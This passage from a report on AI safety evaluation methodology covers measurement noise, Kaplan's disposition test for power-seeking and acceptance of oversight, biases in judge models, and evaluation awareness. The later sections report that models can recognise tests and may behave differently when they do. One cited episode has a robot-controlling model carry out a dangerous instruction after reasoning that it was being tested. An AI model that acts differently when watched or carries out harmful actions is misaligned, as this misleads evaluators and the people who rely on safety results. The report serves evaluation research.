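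Researchers at Princeton University describe similar fragility in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often handled technical faults but could fail when someone rephrased the instructions. A safety suite with one phrasing per request can therefore miss failures that ordinary users would trigger.

### An instrument for small changes in behaviour

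Kaplan's test for changes in a model's dispositions combines several of these precautions. He wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions, a model seeking power or resources for itself and a model accepting human oversight, and had a language model paraphrase each question six ways. A third set contained 35 harmful requests. The comparisons between models are paired, and the intervals treat the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases, as independent.

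Every model also answers everything twice so that Kaplan can compare it with itself, in which case the true difference is zero. The 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero in two of 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. The test also reports the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for a model that reasoned before answering and nearly always behaved well, 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier configurations, and 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests.

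Kaplan fixed the equivalence bounds in advance for his earlier instrument, which measures whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its quality. In the study of dispositions, he calculated them afterwards. He had planned around a change of five points but had not formally fixed that margin. A developer using the method for certification would have to fix the margin formally in advance.

Some of the remaining errors are larger than a one-point margin. The same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points across rented servers, and the bounds for the reasoning model do not include this variation. The choice of reference model matters even more. Kaplan compares a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. But training on correct advice alone lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19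 points, so a developer deciding on a release should compare the variant with the current model.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change, but this holds only if the change leaves the judge's error rates the same. Comparing a model with itself can't test this, because both sets of answers have the same style. Scoring the same answers twice can't test it either, because that measures only the judge's consistency, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Kaplan attributes only 2% to 16% of the noise to his classifier because he measured one judge's consistency with itself, while Messing finds judges so important because Messing measured how much they differ from each other. Arawjo's correction would account for a change in error rates if people labelled answers from both versions of the model.

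### What no analysis of scores can repair

If a suite leaves out an important kind of failure, more data from the same suite will make the estimate more precise without covering that failure. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech. Two variants could be equivalent on every item of that benchmark and still differ greatly in how often they produce coded slurs.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. Using a simple measurement of each model's internal activity, they could distinguish test prompts from real conversations clearly better than chance, although the two kinds of prompt also differ in subject and style. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign that the model suspected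 a test. Evaluators who look for recognition only in a model's answers may therefore miss most of it.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. Two other open models showed the same pattern. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and caution, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that it was probably expected to carry out the dangerous instruction, and did so.

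Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In his own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed the same amount of change as the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, distinguishes detecting a test from changing behaviour because of it, so evidence that a model detects a test does not establish that it behaves differently as a result.

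Even a modest effect from test recognition could exceed the margins at issue. Suppose the 15-point gap for DeepSeek were entirely due to recognition, and a new variant recognised tests on an additional 10% of prompts. Its measured failure rate would fall by 1.5 points without any improvement in real use. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployments to make tests harder to recognise.
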